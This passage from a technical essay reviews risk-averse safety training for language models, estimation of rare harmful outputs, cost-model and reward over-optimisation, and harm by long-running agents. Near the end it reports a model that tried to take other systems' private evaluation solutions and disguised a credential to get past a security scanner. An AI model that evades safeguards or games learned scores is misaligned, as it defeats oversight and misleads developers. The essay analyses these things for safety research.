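RAD also has a weighted version, in which the gap at each quantile is multiplied by $w(u)$ before adding up. With $S_w$ and $V_w$ as the weighted scores, the paper proves that if $S_w \ge \kappa$, then

$$\rho_w(\text{reference}) - \rho_w(\text{trained}) \;\ge\; \kappa - V_w$$

The risk measure is certain to fall by κ only if $V_w$ is zero, which means that no quantile with any weight got worse. In the unweighted version, this condition is dominance. The researchers state the condition, but the constraint doesn't enforce it. They say that $V_w$ typically approaches zero as training converges, but they report only the difference between $S_w$ and $V_w$, so readers can't check how close $V_w$ came to zero.

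In the five-response example, most weightings still reward the worse policy:

| Weighting | Weighted score $S_w$ | Risk of the reference policy | Risk of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (the mean) | 2.4 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Linear | 1.92 | 1.8 | 5.28 |
| CVaR, worst 40% | 1.5 | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 0 | 5 | 20 |

The policy scores zero only under the last weighting, because that weighting covers only the response that got worse. A policy can still satisfy a narrow weighting while making some responses worse, but those responses lie further into the tail. Suppose the worst 10% of the reference policy's responses all have a cost of 10. In the trained policy's worst 10%, nine tenths have a cost of −5 and one tenth have a cost of 200. With the CVaR weighting, the score is $0.9 \times 15 = 13.5$, which satisfies the κ of 10 used in the experiments. But CVaR has risen from 10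 to 15.5, and one response in a hundred now has a cost of 200.

One simple repair is to limit $V$, the total amount by which quantiles got worse, instead of requiring a large $S$. Melnyk and colleagues did this by penalising violations of dominance, although they compared preferred with rejected responses, not the harm done by two models. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also penalises violations, because dominance is hard to enforce directly. Another simple repair is to limit $\rho_w$ itself, which is easier to calculate than $S_w$ and gives the theorem's guarantee without its condition.

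A developer could also set targets for a few quantiles instead of constraining the whole distribution. *Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025; not the paper by Cen et al.) lets users specify the improvement they want at any quantile of the reward. It reports better results in the targeted tails on conversation and coding tasks without losing overall performance. But these targets don't account for how bad the outcomes beyond them are.

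### What the experiments measured

A loose constraint can still produce a good model if training doesn't lead to one of the bad models it allows. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with Safe RLHF and with seven weightings of RAD to compare the results. The reference policy was the same model after ordinary fine-tuning on Alpaca's instruction data. Its mean cost was about 0, so they set Safe RLHF's threshold to −10 to match RAD's κ of 10. They ran each method with three random seeds.

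The first test used prompts from the BeaverTails test split and the same cost model that had guided training. The second used HarmBench, a collection of adversarial prompts that played no part in training, with GPT-4o-mini judging which of two responses was less harmful. The results below are averages over the seeds, and ties account for the rest of the HarmBench comparisons:

| Weighting | Responses with negative cost | Fall in the weighted risk, relative to Safe RLHF's fall | HarmBench wins against Safe RLHF | HarmBench losses |
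|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 6% larger | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| Value at risk | 88% | 14% smaller | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| CVaR | 97% | 68% larger | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| Linear | 94% | about the same | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| Wang | 96% | 7% larger | 24.7% | 25.5% |
| Exponential | 96% | 18% larger | 28.0% | 19.9% |
| Power | 96% | 8% larger | 30.4% | 20.7% |

Of Safe RLHF's responses, 93% had a negative cost, compared with 55% of the starting model's. The third column is calculated from the paper's figures, which give differences between models on an arbitrary scale. It compares how far each method lowered that row's risk measure from the reference policy's level.

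The CVaR row contains the best evidence for RAD. This version reduced the average cost of the worst 10% of responses by about two thirds more than Safe RLHF did, although it reduced the overall mean by 9% less. A stricter limit on the mean probably would not produce that pattern. The training seems to have acted less on typical responses and more on the worst ones, as intended. The share of responses with a positive cost also fell from 7% to 3%.

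The version with equal weighting is a rough control, because it uses RAD's critic-free reinforcement learning algorithm but gives the tail no extra weight. It did about as well as Safe RLHF, which suggests that the better results of other versions come from the weighting, not the change of algorithm. This also fits the mathematics, since the unweighted constraint is no stricter than a limit on the mean.

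The other advantages are smaller and less certain. On the chosen risk measure, the equal, linear and value-at-risk versions differed from Safe RLHF by no more than the variation between seeds. On HarmBench, the power and exponential versions won 8 to 10 percentage points more often than they lost, a clear lead given that their rates varied by about 2 to 6 points between seeds. CVaR's lead of 3.7 points was well within its variation between seeds. All seven versions won 67% to 77% of comparisons with the starting model, but Safe RLHF also won 68%.

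Some of the safer versions were less helpful. By the learned reward model's scores, the value-at-risk, CVaR and linear versions beat Safe RLHF's responses less than half the time, while the other four were about as helpful as Safe RLHF. The version with the strongest effect on the tail was therefore less helpful, a trade-off the researchers consider acceptable for uses such as medical or legal advice.

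The paper reports a tail statistic only for the worst 10% of responses, and only as a difference between models. It gives no absolute CVaR, no figure for the worst 1% or 0.1%, and no highest cost. HarmBench win rates don't provide this information, because the judge only picks the less harmful of two responses, so a loss counts the same whether the losing response is slightly rude or lethal. The experiments support the claim that RAD can improve the worst tenth of responses, but they provide no evidence about harm that occurs once in a thousand responses.

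The paper says it follows Safe RLHF's procedure for the cost model, but its printed loss, like HC-RLHF's, omits the safe/unsafe labels. "97% safe" may therefore mean that 97% fall below an arbitrary cost threshold. Pooling costs across prompts adds to the problem, since a response may land in the worst 10% only because training on comparisons left its prompt's cost level arbitrary.

No independent group appears to have tested RAD. Three of its four authors also wrote *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, published four months later. That paper returns to a limit on expected cost and doesn't include RAD in its comparisons.

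### How safe is the reference model?

Even perfect dominance only limits harm relative to the reference model. The starting model in these experiments had no safety training, and 45% of its responses had a positive cost. A trained policy with exactly the same costs would satisfy dominance. If the reference gives dangerous instructions once in a thousand responses, the trained policy may do so just as often. RAD's κ requires some further improvement, but the trained policy can make all of it on ordinary responses.

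Dominance over the pooled responses also allows harm to move between prompts. Suppose the reference refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent but writes insults on request, and the trained policy does the opposite. If the cost model gives both harmful answers the same score and both refusals the same score, the two cost distributions are identical and the trained policy satisfies the dominance condition.

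A developer could get a more meaningful limit by choosing a safer reference. RAD uses the same model for the cost comparison and the KL penalty, but the mathematics doesn't require this. The KL penalty could keep the policy close to a helpful model while the dominance constraint compares the policy's costs with a cautious model's. If the constraint were corrected to penalise worse quantiles, this setup would suit a developer who is replacing a deployed model and wants evidence that the new version is no more harmful at any measured quantile.

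## What would a limit on the worst outcomes still miss?

Even a perfectly enforced limit on the worst outcomes covers only harm that appears in a sample and that the cost model scores as harmful. It applies only to prompts like those in the test and, with the scores used so far, only to harm within a single reply. This is true of limits on CVaR, on the positive part of the cost and on every quantile.

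### How much can a clean test rule out?

As with training samples, a test of $n$ independent responses misses harm that occurs at rate $p$ with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this probability to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean test can't rule out with 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Responses, all harmless | Highest rate of harm not ruled out |
|---|---|
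| 83 | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 3 million | one in a million |

Wachi and colleagues tested SACPO's harmlessness on 83 red-team prompts. Even if every response had been harmless, the true rate of harmful responses to such prompts could still have been as high as 3.5%, at 95% confidence. Even a rate of one harmful response per million conversations gives a 63% chance of at least one in a million conversations.

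A measured CVaR has the same gap. Suppose a developer samples 10,000 responses, and the worst ten (0.1%) have an average cost of 5. A kind of response with a cost of 100 could occur 0.03% of the time and still be absent from about one in twenty samples of 10,000. It would make up 30% of the true worst 0.1%, so the true CVaR would be about 34.

A test that finds some kinds of failure may still miss others. Statisticians call the total probability of the unseen kinds the *missing mass*. The Good-Turing estimate of it is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of samples. If 1,000 responses contain 12 kinds of failure, five of which occur only once, the next response has roughly a 0.5% chance of containing a new kind. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) applies this idea to deciding when to release a system. A developer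 should release it only once the chance of a new kind of failure is small enough. The paper also describes a way to reach a valid answer with fewer human labels. But the missing mass doesn't measure severity, and a new kind of failure may be far more severe than any known one.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Most safety tests sample one response per prompt, or a few. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests. They used no jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). An automatic judge then decided which responses were harmful. The table compares this with taking only the single response that greedy search produces:

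| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 0.3% | 17.9% |

All five models had received safety training. Sampling more responses can change which model looks safer. With few samples, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model responded harmfully to fewer requests than Qwen2.5, but the order reversed after 1,000 samples per request.

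The right-hand column depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, it would flag at least one response to 63% of the requests, even for a model that never did any harm. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that false alarms are rarer than one in 10,000, at least for Olmo's style of writing, so they probably don't explain most of the Llama and Qwen results. Still, Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges of this kind make mistakes.

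### Estimating harms too rare to sample

Drawing 10,000 responses to every prompt is expensive, and it still can't measure a rate of one in a million. *Importance sampling* gets around this by drawing responses from a different model $q$, which does harm more often, and correcting for the difference. With $h(x,y) = 1$ for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one, the estimated probability of harm under the policy $\pi$ is

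$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\, h(x,y_i), \qquad y_i \sim q$$

Suppose a policy gives a certain harmful response once in a million attempts, and the unsafe model gives it once in ten. About 50 of 500 samples from the unsafe model will contain it. Each of these gets a weight of $10^{-6}/0.1 = 0.00001$, so the estimate of the policy's rate is $50 \times 0.00001/500$, or one in a million. Its standard error is about 13% of the true value. Ordinary sampling would need about 55 million responses for the same precision.

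The estimate can also be badly wrong with no sign of the error. Suppose there is a second harmful response, which the policy also gives once in a million attempts but the unsafe model gives only once in a billion. The 500 samples will almost certainly not include it, so the estimate will be half the true rate. If it did appear, it would count as 1,000 harmful responses and push the estimated probability above 1. The unsafe model therefore has to give the same kinds of harmful responses as the policy, in similar proportions.

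Angell and colleagues made their unsafe models by *activation steering*. They took the difference between a model's average internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, and added a multiple of it to the activations while the model generated text. To keep the unsafe model close to the original, they could blend the two models' token probabilities or switch back to the original after a number of tokens. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

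This comparison leaves out the rarest harms. It excludes requests for which none of the 10,000 ordinary samples was harmful, because there was nothing to compare the estimate with. Some published estimates are as low as five in a trillion, and the experiments can't show whether those are right.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, checked estimates of much smaller probabilities by choosing events whose true probability they could establish independently. They built the unsafe model by training a copy of the original to make the event more likely, with a penalty to stop it from concentrating on a few easy routes. The training used a substitute signal that rises as the event gets closer, so it needed no examples of the event itself. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, the signal could be the probability of the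 delete command.

They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For events rarer than one in 10 million that depended on particular tokens appearing, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the computation used for training. With 128 samples on the smaller model, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude) of the true probability. An event with a true probability of one in 100 million might therefore be estimated at anywhere from one in 1.6 billion to one in 6 million. Such estimates are precise enough to distinguish a negligible risk from a serious one, but not to certify that a risk is below a set threshold.

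Yang and colleagues point out that the observed samples can't prove that the unsafe model covers every way the event can happen. The events were also easy to define exactly, whereas recognising harm usually requires a judge.

### Rare inputs and estimates of zero

These methods keep the prompt fixed and look for rare responses. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) instead looks for rare inputs. It studies models that always choose the most likely token, and estimates how often a random input makes the model produce a particular token. Wu and Hilton measured the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, by running the model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

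Importance sampling over inputs worked best, but it relies on finding inputs that trigger the token, which may be infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen hash, but the probability of getting that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. They therefore also tried *activation extrapolation*, which fits a distribution to the model's internal activations and calculates how often that distribution would produce the token. One version splits each of $n$ activations into two parts and recombines the parts in all $n^2$ ways, as if they were independent. This was less accurate than importance sampling but better than ordinary sampling.

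*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) examined how such estimates go wrong. Importance sampling returns exactly zero when a search over inputs finds no trigger, and a developer could easily mistake that for safety. The recombination method avoids zeros but tends to overestimate rare events, because the two parts aren't independent. The paper's own method was less biased and often did best when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the recombination method could do best because it estimates too high. Someone auditing a model for catastrophic harm might reasonably prefer that bias.

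Both studies used models with only one, two or four layers and predicted a single token. Nobody would measure dangerous advice this way, so the studies support the general approach more than any particular safety estimate.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

A developer can also extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), mostly at Anthropic, measured each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a sampled response to it shows a certain behaviour. They then sorted the prompts by this probability and studied how it grows towards the riskiest ones.

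Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches. The method assumes that $-\log Q(n)$ shrinks by a constant factor each time $n$ grows tenfold. It estimates that factor from the ten riskiest prompts in the test. In this invented example, the factor is two thirds:

| Share of prompts | Elicitation probability they reach | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 1% | one in a million | measured |
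| Riskiest 0.1% | one in 10,000 | measured |
| Riskiest 0.01% | about one in 460 | forecast |
| Riskiest 0.001% | about one in 60 | forecast |

A test of 1,000 prompts, with one response to each, would probably have found no harm in this case. But according to the forecast, a set of 100,000 prompts would include one that produces the behaviour about once in every 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk of the riskiest prompt in 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, this fell to 72%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the forecasts that were off by more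 than a factor of ten must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, which is better than the 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled complete responses and checked them for a keyword that indicated the harmful information, with an average error of only 0.17 orders of magnitude. The forecasts extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and they assumed that deployment prompts come from the same source as test prompts.

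Rare-event estimates like these would suit RAD and RSA, whose experiments sampled too few responses to measure severe harm that occurs once in 10,000 attempts. They would help only with sampling error, because any mistakes in the judge or cost model that defines the event would carry over into the estimate.

### When the cost model is wrong about the tail

Safe RLHF's unified cost model misclassifies about 14% of test responses, labeling safe ones unsafe or unsafe ones safe. Many of these are probably borderline, so the figure doesn't directly measure how well the model ranks the worst responses. But ranking the worst responses takes far greater accuracy than telling safe from unsafe, because severe harm is so rare.

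Suppose 1,000 of a million responses are severely harmful, and a cost model gives a very high cost to 90% of the severe ones and 1% of the others. The high-cost responses then include 900 severe ones and 9,990 false alarms. If their costs are in random order, only about 83 of the 1,000 responses with the highest costs are severe. A limit on the CVaR of the worst 0.1% would then mostly train the model against responses that aren't severely harmful. For half of the high-cost responses to be severe, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.09%.

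Scoring a harmful response as safe is the more dangerous error, because training selects for it. Suppose 10% of the reference policy's responses are harmful, and the cost model scores a tenth of these as safe. A strict limit on the worst outcomes removes every response that the cost model scores as harmful. That leaves 90 safe responses for every harmful one, so about 1.1% of the trained policy's responses are harmful. The cost model scores all the remaining responses as safe, so every quantile of the measured cost is in the safe range.

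The reward can then make the remaining harm more common, because Safe RLHF's helpfulness scores may favour harmful answers. If an unrecognised harmful answer has a reward 2 higher than a safe one, the exact solution multiplies its odds by $e^{2/\beta}$:

| β | Odds of unrecognised harm change by a factor of | Share of harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 7.4 | 7.6% |
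| 0.5 | 55 | 38% |
| 0.1 | 485 million | practically 100% |

The last row is an extreme case, because real training stops well short of the exact solution and not every missed harm gets a high reward. But a stricter limit wouldn't help in any of the rows, because the learned cost of these responses is already low. Only a better cost model, a stronger KL penalty or a reward that doesn't favour harmful answers would help.

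### Pushing a learned score too far

This is a form of *over-optimisation*, in which a learned score keeps improving while the quality it is supposed to measure stops improving or gets worse. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the standard experiment, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton designed. A large "gold" reward model replaces human judges and labels the data for a smaller reward model. Researchers then train a policy on the smaller model's score and track both models' scores. The gold score rises at first and often falls later, while the smaller model's score keeps rising. Larger reward models and more training data reduce the problem.

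Limits can help with this. Moskovitz and colleagues proposed in 2023 to treat over-optimisation as a constraint problem. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version with a single learned reward model:

1. Train policies on the learned reward without a KL penalty, and plot their gold score against it.
2. Find the learned reward at which the gold score peaks, called the *proxy point*.
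3. Train a new policy to stay as close as possible to the reference policy while its learned reward reaches the proxy point, using a Lagrange multiplier.

Here the reward and the KL penalty swap roles. Training minimizes the KL divergence while requiring the learned reward to reach a target, so nothing pushes the policy beyond that target.

A cost threshold has a similar benefit. Once the measured cost meets the limit, λ falls and training no longer pushes the model toward responses whose harm the cost model underestimates. RePO has less of this protection because its λ never falls. Its safety gain on Alpaca-7B was larger when measured by the cost model used in training than when judged by GPT-4o. Over-optimisation may explain only part of this difference, since GPT-4o judged a broader set of prompts.

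The proxy-point method needs a more trustworthy score to locate the peak. For common harms, people can label samples from several stages of training and see when the true rate stops falling. But if a harm occurs once in a million responses, the labelled samples would almost never contain an example, so nobody would see the turning point. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, recommends testing the finished system with fresh human judgements and adversarial prompts instead of relying on a high learned score.

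### Prompts outside the test

A limit on CVaR does protect against some changes in what users ask. CVaR over the worst share α equals the highest mean cost that anyone could produce by changing the mix of test outcomes, as long as no outcome becomes more than $1/\alpha$ times as common:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(P) = \max\big\{\,\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c] \;:\; Q \le P/\alpha\,\big\}$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of outcomes in the test and $Q$ is any permitted new mix.

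In the earlier example of a changing mix, attackers raised the share of harmful attempts (mean cost +3, against −5 for ordinary prompts) from 10% to 70%, and the overall mean rose to +0.6. Because the attempts became seven times as common, the relevant CVaR is the one over the worst seventh of the original mix. It is also +0.6 if every prompt has exactly the mean cost for its kind. A limit of 0 on this CVaR would have rejected the model before the attack, while the same limit on the mean would have passed it.

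This protection doesn't extend to prompts that were missing from the test, since multiplying a probability of zero by seven still gives zero. The missing prompts can be ordinary ones. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. Some rewordings changed the estimated probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading prejudice, the estimated probability for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from about one in 8 million with the original wording to 28% with the worst rewording.

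That example compares one wording with the worst of 25, so it exaggerates the effect of a typical change. The experiments also could not verify the very low estimate. The high estimates are more reliable, because ordinary sampling from the riskiest rewordings quickly produced harmful responses.

The variation is somewhat predictable across a whole set of prompts. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the reworded requests to predict how likely the other 70% were to include a prompt above a given level of risk, and the predictions were accurate. But both sets came from the same requests and the same rewording model. Jones and colleagues also leave changes in the source of prompts to later work, and note that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model.

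Unfamiliar prompts pose the same problem in training as in testing. The RePO model was weak on requests for everyday advice that is physically dangerous, and no choice of quantile during training would have corrected this, because the training prompts barely covered that kind of harm.

### Harm spread over many actions

The cost models in Safe RLHF and its successors score one reply to one prompt. An agent carries out a task through a long series of actions, such as running code or sending messages. The series can do harm even if each action looks acceptable on its own.

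OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a case. During limited internal use of a model built to work on its own for long periods, the company saw unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations had missed. In one task, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the server that ran the evaluation. A security scanner detected a login credential and blocked the attempt. The model then disguised the credential so that the scanner would not recognise it, and stated this purpose in its written reasoning.

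Constrained Markov decision processes can handle long tasks in principle, because they limit the total cost over all the steps. But scoring each action separately can miss harm that the actions cause together. If a cost model gives each of 50 actions a cost of −2, the total is −100 and no quantile of the action costs is above zero, yet the sequence can still have an outcome that nobody would have approved. A developer could instead score the complete record of a task, but then a run lasting several hours yields a single cost. Showing that a harmful outcome occurs less than once in a million runs would take about 3 million runs without one.

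Testing a task in stages can reduce this number, but the result then depends on what happens after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) models a dangerous task as a series of milestones that an agent must pass in order. Evaluators start the agent at each milestone and record whether it gets through. Suppose there are four milestones, and the agent has a 1% chance of passing each one per attempt. If every failure sends it back to the start, its chance of finishing within 100 attempts is about one in a million. If it keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in 100 attempts, and the chance is 1.8%.

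The number of attempts that a clean test can cover therefore depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. From ten failed attempts at each of four milestones, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues can certify, at 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts if failures erase all progress. If the agent keeps its progress, they can certify this for only 10 attempts.

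Both results assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in real use than it was in the test, whatever has happened before. The test doesn't check this, and it could easily be false. If an agent has found a weakness that gets it past one safeguard, the same weakness may get it past the next. In the extreme case, one hidden factor decides every attempt, so an agent that passes each of two milestones 1% of the time would pass both 1% of the time, instead of 0.01%.

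OpenAI responded to its incidents mainly with measures outside the cost-limit framework. It paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, and trained the model to remember instructions over long runs. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. OpenAI gives no rates, and no outside group checked the results.

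The post does not mention training under a limit on average or worst-case harm. It describes one internal model, so it is only weak evidence about how OpenAI trains its other models and no evidence about other developers. The published experiments with these limits were also much smaller in scale. SafeDPO's largest model had 13 billion parameters, most of the others had about 7 billion or fewer, and nearly all the safety tests used single replies.
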